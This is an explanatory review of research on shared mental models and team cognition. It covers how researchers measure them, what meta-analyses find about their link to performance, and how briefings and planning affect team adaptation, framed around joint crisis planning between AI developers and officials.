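# Shared mental models and team coordination under novel conditions, with their bearing on joint planning for an AI crisis

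## What is a shared mental model and how is it measured?

A shared mental model is knowledge about a task and a team that the team's members organise in a similar way, so that they form compatible expectations of what will happen and what each of them will do. Psychologists introduced the idea around 1990 and have since studied it in infantry sections, operating theatres, software projects, nuclear power plants and laboratory games. It is one of several ideas within team cognition, a term for how a team organises and distributes what its members know. Most of the research concerns small teams with one employer and one task. It is harder to say whether separate organisations could build a similar understanding, as AI companies and governments might wish to do before a crisis. The answer depends on what the term covers and how researchers measure it.

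The idea of a shared mental model began as an explanation for how expert military teams coordinate. The psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas wrote that such teams "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate", a remark that *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) places at the origin of the field. Psychologists call this implicit coordination, in which members anticipate one another's needs and adjust without requests or an explicit plan. For example, a scrub nurse may have the right clamp ready before the surgeon asks for it. To anticipate correctly, the nurse has to know the operation, its usual order and this surgeon's habits, and the surgeon has to have a compatible understanding of them. Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that this overlap in knowledge replaces the talk that less practised teams need.

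That was an inference from behaviour, and teams might also coordinate silently out of drill or because the equipment leaves them few choices. To test the proposal, researchers had to examine what members know separately from how well they perform. A decade later, in *Reflections On Shared Cognition*, Cannon-Bowers and Salas (2001) were still asking what "shared" means and how to measure it.

### What the models contain

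The idea of an individual mental model is older than the team version. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how engineers and psychologists used the phrase and found three common purposes, which their definition includes: a mental model is the mechanism a person uses to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. For example, a driver's mental model of a car includes the expectation that it will take longer to stop on a wet road. Team researchers usually cite Rouse and Morris's 1986 journal version of this definition.

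Rouse and Morris had doubts about the term "mental model". They warned that if it becomes another word for knowledge, researchers will discover only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks", and they conceded that their own definition did not remove this danger. They also thought that nobody would ever see completely into the "black box" of another person's model. In one experiment they review, Kessel and Wickens trained some people to control a system by hand and others to watch an automatic controller. Those who had practised by hand were later better at monitoring the system, so the experimenters inferred that the two groups had formed different models, which they could not observe directly. Team researchers cannot observe them directly either, so a diagram of someone's mental model is always the researcher's reconstruction.

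What would a team need to have in common? Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse answered in 1993 with four models, which Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, summarise as follows:

- The equipment model covers the technology and tools with which the team works.
- The task model covers procedures, strategies, contingencies and the conditions around the team.
- The team interaction model covers responsibilities, norms and patterns of interaction.
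- The team model covers what members understand of one another's knowledge, skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses.

Later researchers mostly work with two models instead of four. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000), a study of 56 pairs of students flying simulated combat missions, combined the equipment and task models into a taskwork model, and the team interaction and team models into a teamwork model. This division is convenient, but van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* that researchers have assumed it more often than they have tested it. They argue that knowing how members should communicate is a different kind of knowledge from knowing which member has a given expertise. Their questionnaire keeps the four original parts and adds a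 fifth, on time, because teams also need a common understanding of when work has to be done.

Even the coarse division between taskwork and teamwork models is useful for thinking about surprises. An unfamiliar equipment failure can make a crew's taskwork model wrong within seconds, while its teamwork model, which covers who decides and who is good at what, remains accurate. Lim and Klein expected teamwork models to matter more in the field than in the laboratory for a similar reason, but taskwork models were the better predictor among the soldiers they studied.

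### Similarity, accuracy and knowing who knows what

Similarity is how closely team members' mental models match one another, and accuracy is how closely those models match a standard, which in practice is nearly always the models of experts. Mathieu and his co-authors write that "similarity does not equal quality". A team whose members agree on the wrong priorities will coordinate smoothly in pursuit of a secondary goal.

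Accuracy and similarity are not independent. If every member's model is close to the expert's, the members' models must also be close to one another, though members can also agree on a model that is wrong. Accuracy also depends on who counts as an expert, and experts can differ without any of them being wrong. For this reason, Mathieu and his colleagues, in a later study, compared teams' models with those of several experts and referred to a model's "quality" instead of its accuracy.

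Shared mental models also differ from transactive memory, in which team members know different things and know who knows what. The psychologist Wegner described transactive memory in 1987, and Moreland and colleagues used it in the 1990s to explain why teams whose members had trained together outperformed teams whose members had trained individually. On this view, a team benefits from differences in knowledge as long as its members know whom to ask. For example, a surgeon does not need to know as much about drug doses as the anaesthetist does, but does need to know that the anaesthetist has that knowledge and to trust it.

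The boundary between shared mental models and transactive memory is blurred in practice. Knowing who knows what is close to what Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse included in their team model, so a team with good transactive memory already holds one kind of knowledge in common. Researchers have done little to clarify the distinction. Of the 65 studies of team cognition that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus gathered, only four examined both. The distinction still matters in practice for any group of specialists, because they could never learn all of one another's subjects but could learn whom to ask.

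### From ratings to a network

The most common way to measure a mental model starts with a list of concepts. Lim and Klein used this method in a study of 71 infantry sections in the Singapore Army. They asked five experienced trainers what makes such a section effective, and used the answers to write 14 statements about taskwork, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation", and 14 about teamwork, such as "Team members trust each other". Each soldier then rated how related every pair of statements within each list was, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A list of *n* concepts gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so each list of 14 gave 91 pairs, and each soldier made 182 judgements.

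A table of 91 ratings is noisy, so researchers use an algorithm called Pathfinder to reduce it to a network in which concepts are points and the important relations are links. Pathfinder works with distances, and closely related concepts have a small distance between them. It keeps the direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts is shorter. Lim and Klein illustrate this with three concepts. If A and B are at distance 1, B and C at distance 3, and A and C at distance 5, the route from A to C through B has length 4, so Pathfinder drops the direct link between A and C and keeps the other two.

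The last step compares two people's networks. Let *X* be the number of links that both networks contain, and *T* the number of links in the first network plus the number in the second. Then

similarity = *X* / (*T* − *X*).

*T* counts every common link twice, so *T* − *X* is the number of distinct links across the two networks. The score, known as the Jaccard index, is the proportion of these links that the two people have in common. It ranges from 0 when they share no links to 1 when their networks are identical. If one network has four links and the other has only three of those four, the score is 3/(7 − 3), or 0.75.

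An invented example shows how the similarity of mental models can differ from their accuracy. Two firefighters and an expert each rate how closely related each pair of five concepts is: the location of the fire, hose placement, ventilation, the search for occupants, and withdrawal. Pathfinder reduces each person's ten ratings to four links.

| Link | Member 1 | Member 2 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
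| Fire location – hose placement | yes | yes | yes |
| Hose placement – ventilation | yes | yes | no |
| Ventilation – search | yes | yes | no |
| Search – withdrawal | yes | no | no |
| Ventilation – withdrawal | no | yes | no |
| Fire location – ventilation | no | no | yes |
| Fire location – search | no | no | yes |
| Fire location – withdrawal | no | no | yes |

The two members share three of five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Each shares only one of seven distinct links with the expert, so the team's accuracy is 1/7, or about 0.14. The expert ties every decision to where the fire is, while the two members think of the job as a chain of steps in which the search depends on ventilation. They would predict each other well, but both would be slow to change the search if the fire moved.

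For a larger team, researchers average the scores of every pair of members. Accuracy is the members' average score against the expert network, which Lim and Klein built from the ratings of three army captains. Ten weeks after the sections had formed, average similarity was only 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork models. Some of that similarity would arise by chance. Two networks of 13 links each, the fewest that can connect 14 concepts, would score about 0.08 if the links were placed at random. The captains scored 0.71 with one another on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork. Mental models described as "shared" in this research are therefore similar only to some degree, which is usually low.

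An average can also hide members whose mental models differ from their teammates'. In one eight-man section that Lim and Klein report, pairs scored from 0.08 to 0.53, and two men never scored above 0.24 with anyone else. If the team's next move depended on either of them, the section's average would be a poor predictor of what would happen.

A high rating indicates that two things are related but not how. If one soldier believes that strict adherence to procedure makes a section effective and another believes that it holds the section back, both could rate the pair at 7, and the formula would count them as agreeing. Some researchers avoid this problem by using a scale from −4 to +4, on which a negative number means that more of one thing requires less of the other.

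### How to read a correlation

Most findings in this field are correlations (*r*), which describe how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a set of teams. A correlation ranges from −1 to +1. If the two quantities were plotted against each other, the teams would lie exactly on a rising straight line at +1 and on a falling one at −1, while 0 means there is no straight-line relation. By a common rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, a correlation of 0.10 is small and one of 0.30 is medium.

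Squaring a correlation gives the "variance explained", the share of the variation between teams in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. In Lim and Klein's sections, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models correlated at 0.57, which squares to 0.32, so about a third of the variation in accuracy went with variation in similarity. A correlation of 0.30 explains only 9 per cent of the variation. A correlation of that size can still matter a good deal across many teams, but it is a weak basis for predicting what one team will do.

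"Explained" is a statistical term here and does not mean "caused". For example, better instructors could make a section's models both more similar and more accurate, without either property producing the other. To find out what a measure adds, researchers first let other variables, such as experience, explain as much as they can, and then report the additional share that the measure explains. This controls only for the variables they included.

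### Why the choice of measure changes the results

Relatedness ratings take a long time to collect, and researchers have several alternatives. In concept mapping, members put a given set of actions in the order they think the actions should happen, and the researcher counts the steps that two members place in the same sequence. In card sorting, members group cards into piles that make sense to them. In cognitive mapping, the researcher builds the map from what members say or write in their own words, so the concepts come from the members, but coding the material takes judgement and time.

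Rating scales are the quickest option. Members respond to statements or rate the importance of single items on a fixed scale, which records what they believe but not how they connect those beliefs. Some scales depart further from the original idea by having members judge whether the team has a common understanding at all. Van Rensburg and colleagues defend such questions because a team unaware of its agreement may fail to use it, but they acknowledge that the answers can falsely indicate agreement. This is a serious drawback for crisis planning, because a group that wrongly believes it agrees has little reason to check.

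Scores from these methods barely agree, which suggests that the methods don't all measure the same thing. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* reports an experiment in which 96 pairs of students learned a flight-combat game and then judged the same eight concepts by relatedness, by sequence, and by how strongly each concept increases or decreases another. The strongest correlation between any two methods had an absolute value of 0.26, equivalent to about 7 per cent of shared variance. Applying the same similarity formula to the different kinds of judgement barely increased the agreement, so the disagreement came mainly from what the students were asked to judge. For example, two people can agree on which concepts are related but disagree on their order.

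Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, found much the same with 56 four-person teams running a simulated city. They measured each team's view of ten decisions with Pathfinder networks, priority rankings and importance ratings. Similarity in the networks correlated at 0.42 with similarity in the rankings, but rankings and ratings correlated at only 0.02. After allowing for gaming experience and earlier results, the networks explained a further 12 per cent of the variance in how fast teams adapted to a disaster, nearly all of it through accuracy. The rankings and ratings added only 2 or 3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size, so a researcher using only those two measures would have concluded that mental models made no difference. However, the teams completed the measures after two of the three rounds that followed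 the disaster, so adapting successfully may have improved their mental models, as well as better models helping them adapt.

*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on this point. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of 23 earlier studies with about 1,500 teams. The average correlation between the similarity of members' mental models and team process (how members plan, coordinate and back one another up) was 0.27 in studies that used relatedness ratings, 0.17 with concept maps or card sorting, and −0.05 with rating scales. Random measurement error weakens correlations, so these figures are corrected to estimate what they would be without it. For relatedness ratings, the correction raised the figure from 0.24 to 0.27. Similarity correlated positively with team performance whichever method researchers used.

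DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the organisation of knowledge matters for how members work together, and that measures which leave it out will not detect the connection. The pattern fits the theory, since anticipating a teammate depends on knowing what leads to what. But it rests on only six studies that used relatedness ratings, three that used maps or cards and five that used rating scales. The rating-scale results varied so much that the true correlation in a given setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.4. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus advise against fine comparisons between methods. A finding about "shared mental models" is therefore best read alongside the question the researchers asked the team.

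### Routine and novel tasks

A task is routine for a team when the procedures it has practised fit the situation, and novel when they do not and the members have to work out another approach. Whether a task is routine does not depend on how difficult it is. Lim and Klein studied soldiers who were assessed on laying ambushes and securing bridges in the jungle. The work was demanding, but these were standard jobs for an infantry section and the army had trained the soldiers for them, so Lim and Klein's results concern routine tasks.

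The city simulation contained both kinds. For the first three rounds, a team did well by cutting taxes and paying for public services, which attracted residents. Then a mock newscast announced an earthquake. Residents would leave in large numbers unless the team built new power plants, cleared damaged land and built hospitals, none of which had been critical before. A team that continued its growth strategy would fail, even if it carried the strategy out competently. Researchers use the term "team adaptation" for changing how a team works in response to such an event.

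Theorists expect shared mental models to be most valuable when events move too fast for discussion and members must act on what they already understand. Novelty makes their accuracy much harder to establish, though. Resick and colleagues could score their teams against an expert network because three members of the research team knew the game and had worked out what the damaged city needed. When an event is new to everyone, no expert can supply the correct network beforehand, so researchers can measure agreement within a team long before anyone can tell whether the team is right.

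## How closely does shared understanding track team performance?

Teams with a stronger shared understanding usually perform better, but the relation is moderate. Across about a hundred studies, the correlation between team cognition and performance averages 0.35, which corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variance in performance. It is less clear how shared understanding would improve performance, and how much of the correlation has another cause. For example, able members may both learn the task faster and do it better.

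### Student pairs and infantry sections

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu and his colleagues tested whether student pairs with more similar mental models worked together better and performed better on simulated missions. Pairs with more similar taskwork or teamwork models had better team processes, and pairs with better processes performed better. After controlling for these processes, the researchers detected no remaining relation between similarity and performance. This pattern is called full mediation, meaning that similar models improve teamwork and better teamwork accounts for the whole benefit. But with only 56 pairs, the study could have missed a small direct effect.

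*Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* reports an experiment in which teams planned a construction project on a computer. Good team processes improved their results, and the improvement was larger in teams whose members had similar models of teamwork. This points to a different role for shared understanding, in that it may make good teamwork more valuable instead of producing it. If similar models produce coordination, building them before a crisis should help by itself. If they only make coordination more effective, the participants also need to practise working together.

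Lim and Klein tested the idea outside the laboratory, in 71 infantry sections of the Singapore Army. The army had assigned soldiers to the sections at random and given them all the same training programme. Three weeks after Lim and Klein measured the soldiers' mental models, assessors watched each section carry out six tasks in a day and rated its efficiency and the quality of its work. These ratings correlated most strongly with the accuracy of taskwork models (0.42), followed by the similarity of taskwork models (0.29), the accuracy of teamwork models (0.23) and the similarity of teamwork models (0.21). Lim and Klein contrast this direct relation with the one among the students, which team processes mediated, and suggest that sections under fire have little time to talk. But they did not measure team processes, so their result is also compatible with mediation.

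A section's battalion explained 29 per cent of the variance in its ratings. Each battalion had its own assessors as well as its own commanders and trainers, so some of this may reflect strict or lenient marking. After allowing for battalion, the similarity and accuracy of taskwork models together explained a further 19 per cent of the variance, and the same measures for teamwork models explained 10 per cent.

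Allowing for battalion also changed whether similarity or accuracy seemed to matter more. A standardised coefficient is the expected change in performance, in standard deviations, when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. With battalion included, the coefficients for taskwork models were 0.32 for similarity and 0.19 for accuracy. Calculated from the published correlations alone, without battalion, they are about 0.08 for similarity and 0.38 for accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that taskwork models are associated with performance, but weak evidence about whether similarity or accuracy matters more. The coefficients for teamwork models were 0.18 for similarity, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and 0.21 for accuracy.

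Lim and Klein found no interaction between similarity and accuracy for either kind of model. This surprised them, as they had expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate, but they noted that interactions are notoriously hard to detect. Their sections also differed little in accuracy, which averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so roughly two-thirds of them scored between 0.16 and 0.24. Few sections, if any, can have agreed closely on a badly wrong model, so the study hardly tested the case that would worry a crisis planner most.

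Mathieu and his colleagues ran another laboratory study in 2005, with 70 pairs, and found a third pattern, which Lim and Klein summarise. Only the similarity of taskwork models was related to processes and performance. The quality of the models had no relation of its own to either, but for teamwork models it interacted with similarity, and pairs did best when they shared a high-quality model.

| | Mathieu and colleagues, 2000 | Mathieu and colleagues, 2005 | Lim and Klein, 2006 |
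|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 56 student pairs | 70 student pairs | 71 infantry sections |
| Does taskwork similarity go with performance? | Yes, through team processes | Yes | Yes |
| Does teamwork similarity? | Yes, through team processes | No | Yes, more weakly |
| Does accuracy or quality? | Not examined | No | Yes |
| Does similarity help more when models are accurate? | Not examined | Yes, for teamwork models | No |

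Chance could explain much of this disagreement. With 71 teams, an observed correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.49. Studies this small can show that a relation probably exists, but not which kind of model matters more.

### What the meta-analyses add

In 2010 DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of team cognition, covering 3,738 teams. After correction for measurement error, team cognition correlated at 0.38 with team performance and 0.43 with team process. These figures combine shared mental models with transactive memory. For shared mental models alone, they found correlations of 0.33 with performance and 0.22 with process in a smaller meta-analysis of 23 studies. The correlation with performance was positive in nearly every setting, but the correlation with process varied so much that it could be zero or slightly negative in some settings.

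Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork: a continuation*, nearly doubled the earlier collection to 128 studies. The correlations fell slightly, to 0.38 with process and 0.35 with performance. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, again found 0.35 with performance, from 107 studies. This is not a third independent confirmation, because the 2017 and 2021 collections both started from the 2010 one, and the 2017 performance analysis also used 107 studies, with almost exactly the same number of teams.

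If team cognition and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 between them means that a team in the top half for team cognition has about a 61 per cent chance of being in the top half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation varies between settings, and Niler and colleagues estimate that it lies between 0.16 and 0.54 in 80 per cent of them.

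The pooled figures also allow a rough check on whether team cognition affects performance only through team process (full mediation). If it did, its correlation with performance would equal its correlation with process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. The figures that Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues use give 0.38 × 0.29, or 0.11. The observed correlation is 0.35, so process as researchers have measured it accounts for only about a third of the correlation. Their own regression also suggests that mediation is not full. Process and team cohesion (members' attachment to the team) together explained 12 per cent of the variance in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 17 per cent.

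Implicit coordination may account for the rest. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that most studies have measured explicit processes, so they would miss a nurse who has the clamp ready before anyone asks. The most obvious objection to the theory is that something else, such as ability or good training, could improve both a team's understanding and its results. Both explanations predict a gap of this kind, so the gap alone doesn't favor either one.

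The meta-analyses do not settle whether common knowledge (shared mental models) or a good division of knowledge (transactive memory) matters more for performance, so a planner would be unwise to choose between them on this evidence. In 2010 transactive memory had the higher correlation with performance, at 0.44 against 0.32 for shared mental models. By 2017 the order had reversed, with 0.29 for transactive memory and 0.39 for shared mental models. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's specialised and scattered teams depend more on a common understanding of the task. But to move the averages that far, the newer studies must have found roughly 0.2 for transactive memory and 0.45 for shared mental models, which is a large change for a few years. The table in the 2017 paper also swaps the numbers of studies that its text gives for the two correlations.

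How researchers judged performance makes a clearer difference. In the 2010 data, shared mental models correlated at 0.42 with ratings by supervisors or team members, but at only 0.26 with objective results such as simulation scores. Raters may give a team credit because its members seem to understand one another, which would inflate the 0.42. Objective results also depend on events outside a team's control, which would lower the 0.26, so the true correlation is probably somewhere between them.

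DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found the weakest relation between shared mental models and performance, 0.25, in action teams such as combat units and surgical teams, where they had expected the strongest. The relation was 0.40 in decision-making teams, which mainly exchange information and choose a course. A group of officials and company executives in a crisis would have more in common with these teams. The 0.40 figure comes from only nine studies with widely varying results, but it is evidence against the view that shared understanding matters only in fast physical work.

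### Where does team cognition matter most?

Niler and colleagues argue that the correlation is higher in some teams than in others because team cognition is only one of several things that help a team coordinate, and the others can substitute for it. For example, members of a team with a clear leader can follow that leader even if they understand the task differently, and people with similar backgrounds may work together easily without having built a shared model as a team. Team cognition should therefore matter most in teams that lack these substitutes.

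To test this, they sorted the studies by features of the teams and compared the average correlations. The table shows, in brackets, how many correlations went into each average.

| Feature | Where the argument predicts a stronger relation | Correlation there | Correlation in the comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mix (such as gender and age) | Mixed teams | 0.42 (8) | 0.32 (12) | As predicted |
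| Expertise | Mixed teams | 0.29 (19) | 0.36 (7) | No reliable difference |
| Authority | Teams without a clear leader | 0.35 (74) | 0.28 (13) | As predicted |
| Time together | Teams together for hours | 0.31 (30) | 0.30 for years (9) | No reliable difference |
| Reliance on outsiders | Highly reliant teams | 0.41 (17) | 0.32 (66) | As predicted |
| Working times | Members working at different times | 0.22 (6) | 0.36 (70) | Opposite |
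| Location | Members in different places | 0.27 (3) | 0.35 (62) | Opposite |

The argument holds for three of the seven features, and some of those results are fragile. Niler and colleagues counted two groups as different if the average of one fell outside the other's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with its data. Reliance on outsiders is the only feature for which each group's average falls outside the other's interval. For authority, the average for teams with a clear leader (0.28) falls outside the interval for leaderless teams, but the average for leaderless teams (0.35) falls well inside the much wider interval for teams with a clear leader.

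They then controlled for the kind of team cognition in each study and how researchers had measured it. Social mix and authority explained none of the remaining differences between studies, although there were too few studies of social mix for a fair test. Reliance on outsiders explained 2 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The two features that had contradicted the argument explained the most, with working times at 7 per cent and location at 5 per cent.

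Niler and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. Scattered teams rely on chat logs, shared documents and similar tools, which may substitute for team cognition. Alternatively, teams that have to be in one place, such as military and medical teams, may do work that depends more on anticipation. Either could be true, but the first weakens the theory, because almost any result will fit if researchers can identify the substitute after seeing which group has the lower correlation. The figures for scattered teams also come from very few studies.

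The result for expertise is also awkward, because specialists from different fields would seem to need a common understanding most. Niler and colleagues suggest that people know roughly what to expect when they work with another profession, so the difference causes less uncertainty. The result for time together is more encouraging for planners, because the correlation was about as strong in teams that had existed for hours as in teams that had existed for years. Members of a newly formed crisis team may therefore still gain from understanding the task in the same way, although the result doesn't show that a new team can build that understanding as easily as an old one.

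A crisis group of AI developers and officials would rely heavily on outsiders and might have no clear leader. The averages suggest that shared understanding tracks performance more closely in teams with either feature, but less closely in teams whose members are in different places, as this group's would be. The result for reliance on outsiders is evidence only about understanding within a team that has to deal with other groups, not between those groups.

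### What the correlations cannot show

Better understanding may improve performance, but success may also improve understanding, since a team that does well can see which of its ideas work. Niler and colleagues treat the direction of cause as an open question. Lim and Klein measured mental models before performance, so the final assessment could not have shaped the models. But the sections had already trained for ten weeks, and the better ones may have been learning from their successes during that time.

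General ability may contribute to both shared understanding and performance. Quick learners would form accurate and similar models sooner, and they would also perform better for other reasons. Neither the 2010 nor the 2017 regression controls for members' ability. If shared understanding had no effect on performance, ability would need to correlate at about 0.6 with both team cognition and performance to produce a correlation of 0.35 between them. That would be high for a single cause, but ability, motivation and good instruction could together produce the same result. Random assignment in the Singapore Army made large differences in ability between sections less likely, although sections of seven or eight soldiers would still have differed by chance.

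The use of students is less of a problem than it might seem, because the correlation with performance in the 2010 data was similar in laboratory studies (0.37) and in the field (0.35), and for shared mental models alone it was 0.32 in both. Experiments and other studies also gave nearly identical results. This does not settle whether shared mental models improve performance, because an experiment can test that only if the researchers change the models themselves, and many experiments change something else and merely measure the models.

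A larger gap is that none of these meta-analyses compares routine tasks with novel ones, so the average of 0.35 may not hold for a team whose procedures no longer fit the situation. The simulated earthquake that Resick and colleagues studied is one of the few cases in which researchers deliberately made a team's strategy obsolete. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues leave to future research whether team cognition matters more or less when a team's circumstances keep changing. To find out, researchers would need to give some teams a better shared understanding than others and then confront all of them with something new.

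## Can briefings and joint planning prepare a team for surprises?

Briefings and planning can give team members a more similar and more accurate understanding of their task within a few hours. Teams with such an understanding tend to change strategy sooner when conditions change, but the evidence that they then get better results is weaker. Much of that evidence comes from simulations in which the researchers knew what the new conditions required and could include it in the briefing. A team facing a real surprise may have nobody who can do this.

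Planning can give a team a plan, shared priorities, or knowledge of how its members reason. For example, a surgical team that talks through an operation may plan to switch to open surgery if the patient bleeds heavily. The team may also agree that stopping a bleed matters more than finishing the repair, and the anaesthetist may learn that this surgeon treats any fall in blood pressure as a sign of bleeding. If the patient's blood pressure instead falls because of an allergic reaction to a drug, the plan does not apply and the agreed priorities help only a little. But the anaesthetist can foresee that the surgeon will look for a bleed, and can speak up at once.

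### An experiment with briefings and novel conditions

In *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) tried to change teams' mental models and then tested the teams in unfamiliar conditions. They assigned 237 undergraduates to 79 three-person tank platoons, which fought missions in a simplified simulation. They varied the quality of the leader's briefing, whether members had training in how to work together, and whether the environment was routine or novel.

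The better briefings gave a platoon what *Team leadership* (Zaccaro, Rittman and Marks, 2001) calls "enriched task information". Platoons that heard them formed more similar and more accurate mental models. The training also affected the models, and platoons with better models communicated and performed better. Both mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in the novel environment than in the routine one.

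The theory predicts this. On a routine mission, platoon members who understand the task poorly can still succeed by following the drill they have practised. In unfamiliar conditions, they have to work out which parts of the drill still apply and tell one another, so gaps in their understanding harm their performance more.

Because the researchers controlled the briefings, the experiment is good evidence that a briefing can change mental models. But they did not control which platoons ended up with good models, so differences in ability could still explain part of the link between models and performance. That link may also have been weaker on routine missions than on novel ones because most platoons did about equally well on the routine missions, leaving little variation in performance to predict.

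The novelty was also limited, because students in both conditions fought tank missions in the same simulation. The novel environment changed the circumstances of a familiar job more than the job itself. A team whose whole task has changed might benefit more from a good briefing because it has more to work out, or benefit less because more of the briefing would be wrong.

### Why reasons help

Zaccaro and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which Burke used the same tank task to find out which parts of a briefing matter. Team members formed more similar and more accurate mental models when leaders told them which response suited which signal from the environment. Teams adapted best when leaders also explained why. For example, an instruction to move into the trees when the enemy appears is useless where there are no trees, but a platoon that knows the trees are meant to hide it from long-range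 guns can look for other cover.

Randall, Resick and DeChurch (2011), in *Building Team Adaptive Capacity*, isolated the effect of giving reasons. They had 74 three-person student teams run a simulated city and then a different one. The first city had plenty of empty land, and it grew best when teams zoned that land, built roads and added power plants. The second had little, and the best strategies there were to rezone for higher density, cut property taxes and give city departments more money.

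Between working on the first city and the second, every team watched a video in which the mayor described six strategies that neighbouring cities had used, including the three that were best for the second city. For about half the teams, chosen at random, the mayor also explained the reasoning behind each strategy, for instance that denser zoning had created housing and jobs. The mayor did not tell either group which strategies to choose.

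The explanations slightly improved the teams' mental models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the published correlations imply that both similarity and accuracy averaged about 0.28 in teams that heard the explanations and 0.24 in teams that did not. The average similarity among the three experts who supplied the standard for accuracy was 0.81. Teams that heard the explanations also tended to adopt the three key strategies sooner, with a correlation of 0.28.

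Teams that changed strategy tended to do better in the second city. Among the worst-performing third of teams, 48 per cent began there with the same two strategies they had used first in the first city, while none of the best-performing third did. Good results in the first city did not predict good results in the second.

Yet the explanations made almost no difference to the measure of success, the second city's final population. Their correlation with it was 0.07, equivalent to about 600 extra residents in a city of 44,000, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Adopting the right strategies sooner correlated at 0.24 with final population. If the explanations helped only by speeding up that adoption, their expected correlation with population would be 0.28 × 0.24, or 0.07, which matches the observed figure. An experiment would need about 1,600 teams to detect such a small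 effect reliably. The explanations may therefore have a real benefit, but probably a small one.

Randall and colleagues measured the teams' mental models after three of the four rounds of decisions in the second city. So, as with the simulated earthquake, adapting may have improved the models as well as being helped by them.

A more basic limitation for crisis planning is that the mayor's briefing came after the change, from someone who knew what might work. In a real surprise, the leader may be as confused as everyone else. Murase and colleagues (2014) studied groups of several teams and found that leaders with more accurate models passed that accuracy on to their followers through what they communicated about strategy. A leader with a wrong model could presumably pass on the errors in the same way.

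### When teams make their own plans

Members who plan together may learn more than members who only listen to a leader. *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance* (Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1999) tested this with two-person teams flying a simulated helicopter gunship. *A Review and Annotated Bibliography of the Literature* (LaJoie and Sterling, 1999) describes the method. The researchers rated how well each team planned before its mission and compared the top third with the bottom third. Each team flew two low-workload segments and two high-workload ones.

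The better planners had more similar mental models. Under high workload, they also made fewer errors and passed on more information before their partner asked for it. Teams can also learn directly how to send information early.

Stout and colleagues concluded that effective planning increases shared understanding. But they rated how well pairs planned instead of assigning it, so more able or more motivated pairs might have done everything better. They also left out the middle third, which makes the relation look stronger than it would across all teams. And the hard segments were busier, which is different from being novel.

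In a 1995 experiment, which LaJoie and Sterling also summarise, Zaccaro, Gualtieri and Minionis told some three-person teams that their results were critical to the study and offered them extra credit for beating an earlier team. They told other teams that their performance was unimportant. All the teams had four minutes to plan a search for oil. The motivated teams planned better, and they outperformed the others when time was short. Since motivation can improve both planning and performance, a correlation between the two is weak evidence that better planning caused better performance.

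Studies of professional crews have the same problem, though their tasks are more realistic. In one, Spiker, Nullmeyer and Silverman observed 67 special-operations aircrew members on a simulated mission during their annual refresher training. Better planning before the mission was associated with higher ratings of coordination, and better coordination with better performance.

### Captains who plan aloud

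The psychologist Judith Orasanu suggested in 1990 that a flight crew's shared general knowledge is not enough in an emergency. The crew also has to build a model of the particular problem, so that everyone understands what is wrong, what might solve it and who should do what. Because the others cannot use what one pilot leaves unsaid, Orasanu expected good crews to say more of this aloud.

Orasanu and Fischer (1992), in *Team Cognition in the Cockpit*, looked for this difference in recordings of airline crews in a realistic flight simulator. Bad weather forced each crew to abandon its landing, and then a hydraulic system failed as the aircraft climbed away. The crew had to choose another airport and lower the landing gear and flaps by hand, a slow job that pilots seldom do. The researchers compared the five crews with the fewest operating errors to the five with the most, separately for two-person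 and three-person crews.

Captains in the better crews stated more plans and strategies, though they did not talk more about the task overall. In the better two-person crews, captains used quiet periods to plan and rehearse for events such as an abandoned landing. After the hydraulic failure, these captains gave fewer commands than before, while captains in the weaker two-person crews gave more. Orasanu and Fischer suggest that planning ahead had saved mental effort for the emergency.

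The three-person crews did not fit this pattern. Their best captains handed the flying to the first officer and talked almost twice as much once the trouble began, so early planning does not always let a crew talk less later. Who did the planning also seemed to matter. First officers in the weaker crews suggested more plans than those in the better crews (0.40 a minute against 0.31), apparently to make up for their captains, but without success. Orasanu and Fischer suspect the captains did not take these suggestions seriously enough.

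This is useful evidence about how expert teams behave, but it comes from only 20 crews at the extremes of performance. Orasanu and Fischer say it cannot show what caused the differences. They recorded what the pilots said but did not measure the pilots' mental models. The emergency was also partly foreseeable, since any crew can discuss beforehand what to do if it cannot land.

### Does telling teams to plan help?

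In *Examining Team Planning Through An Episodic Lens*, DeChurch and Haas (2008) tested the effect of telling teams to plan, using 38 teams in a scavenger hunt. They randomly assigned some teams to plan beforehand and left the rest as a control group. The teams told to plan did more deliberate planning, which sets out a main course of action, but they did not prepare more backup plans or adjust more once the hunt had begun.

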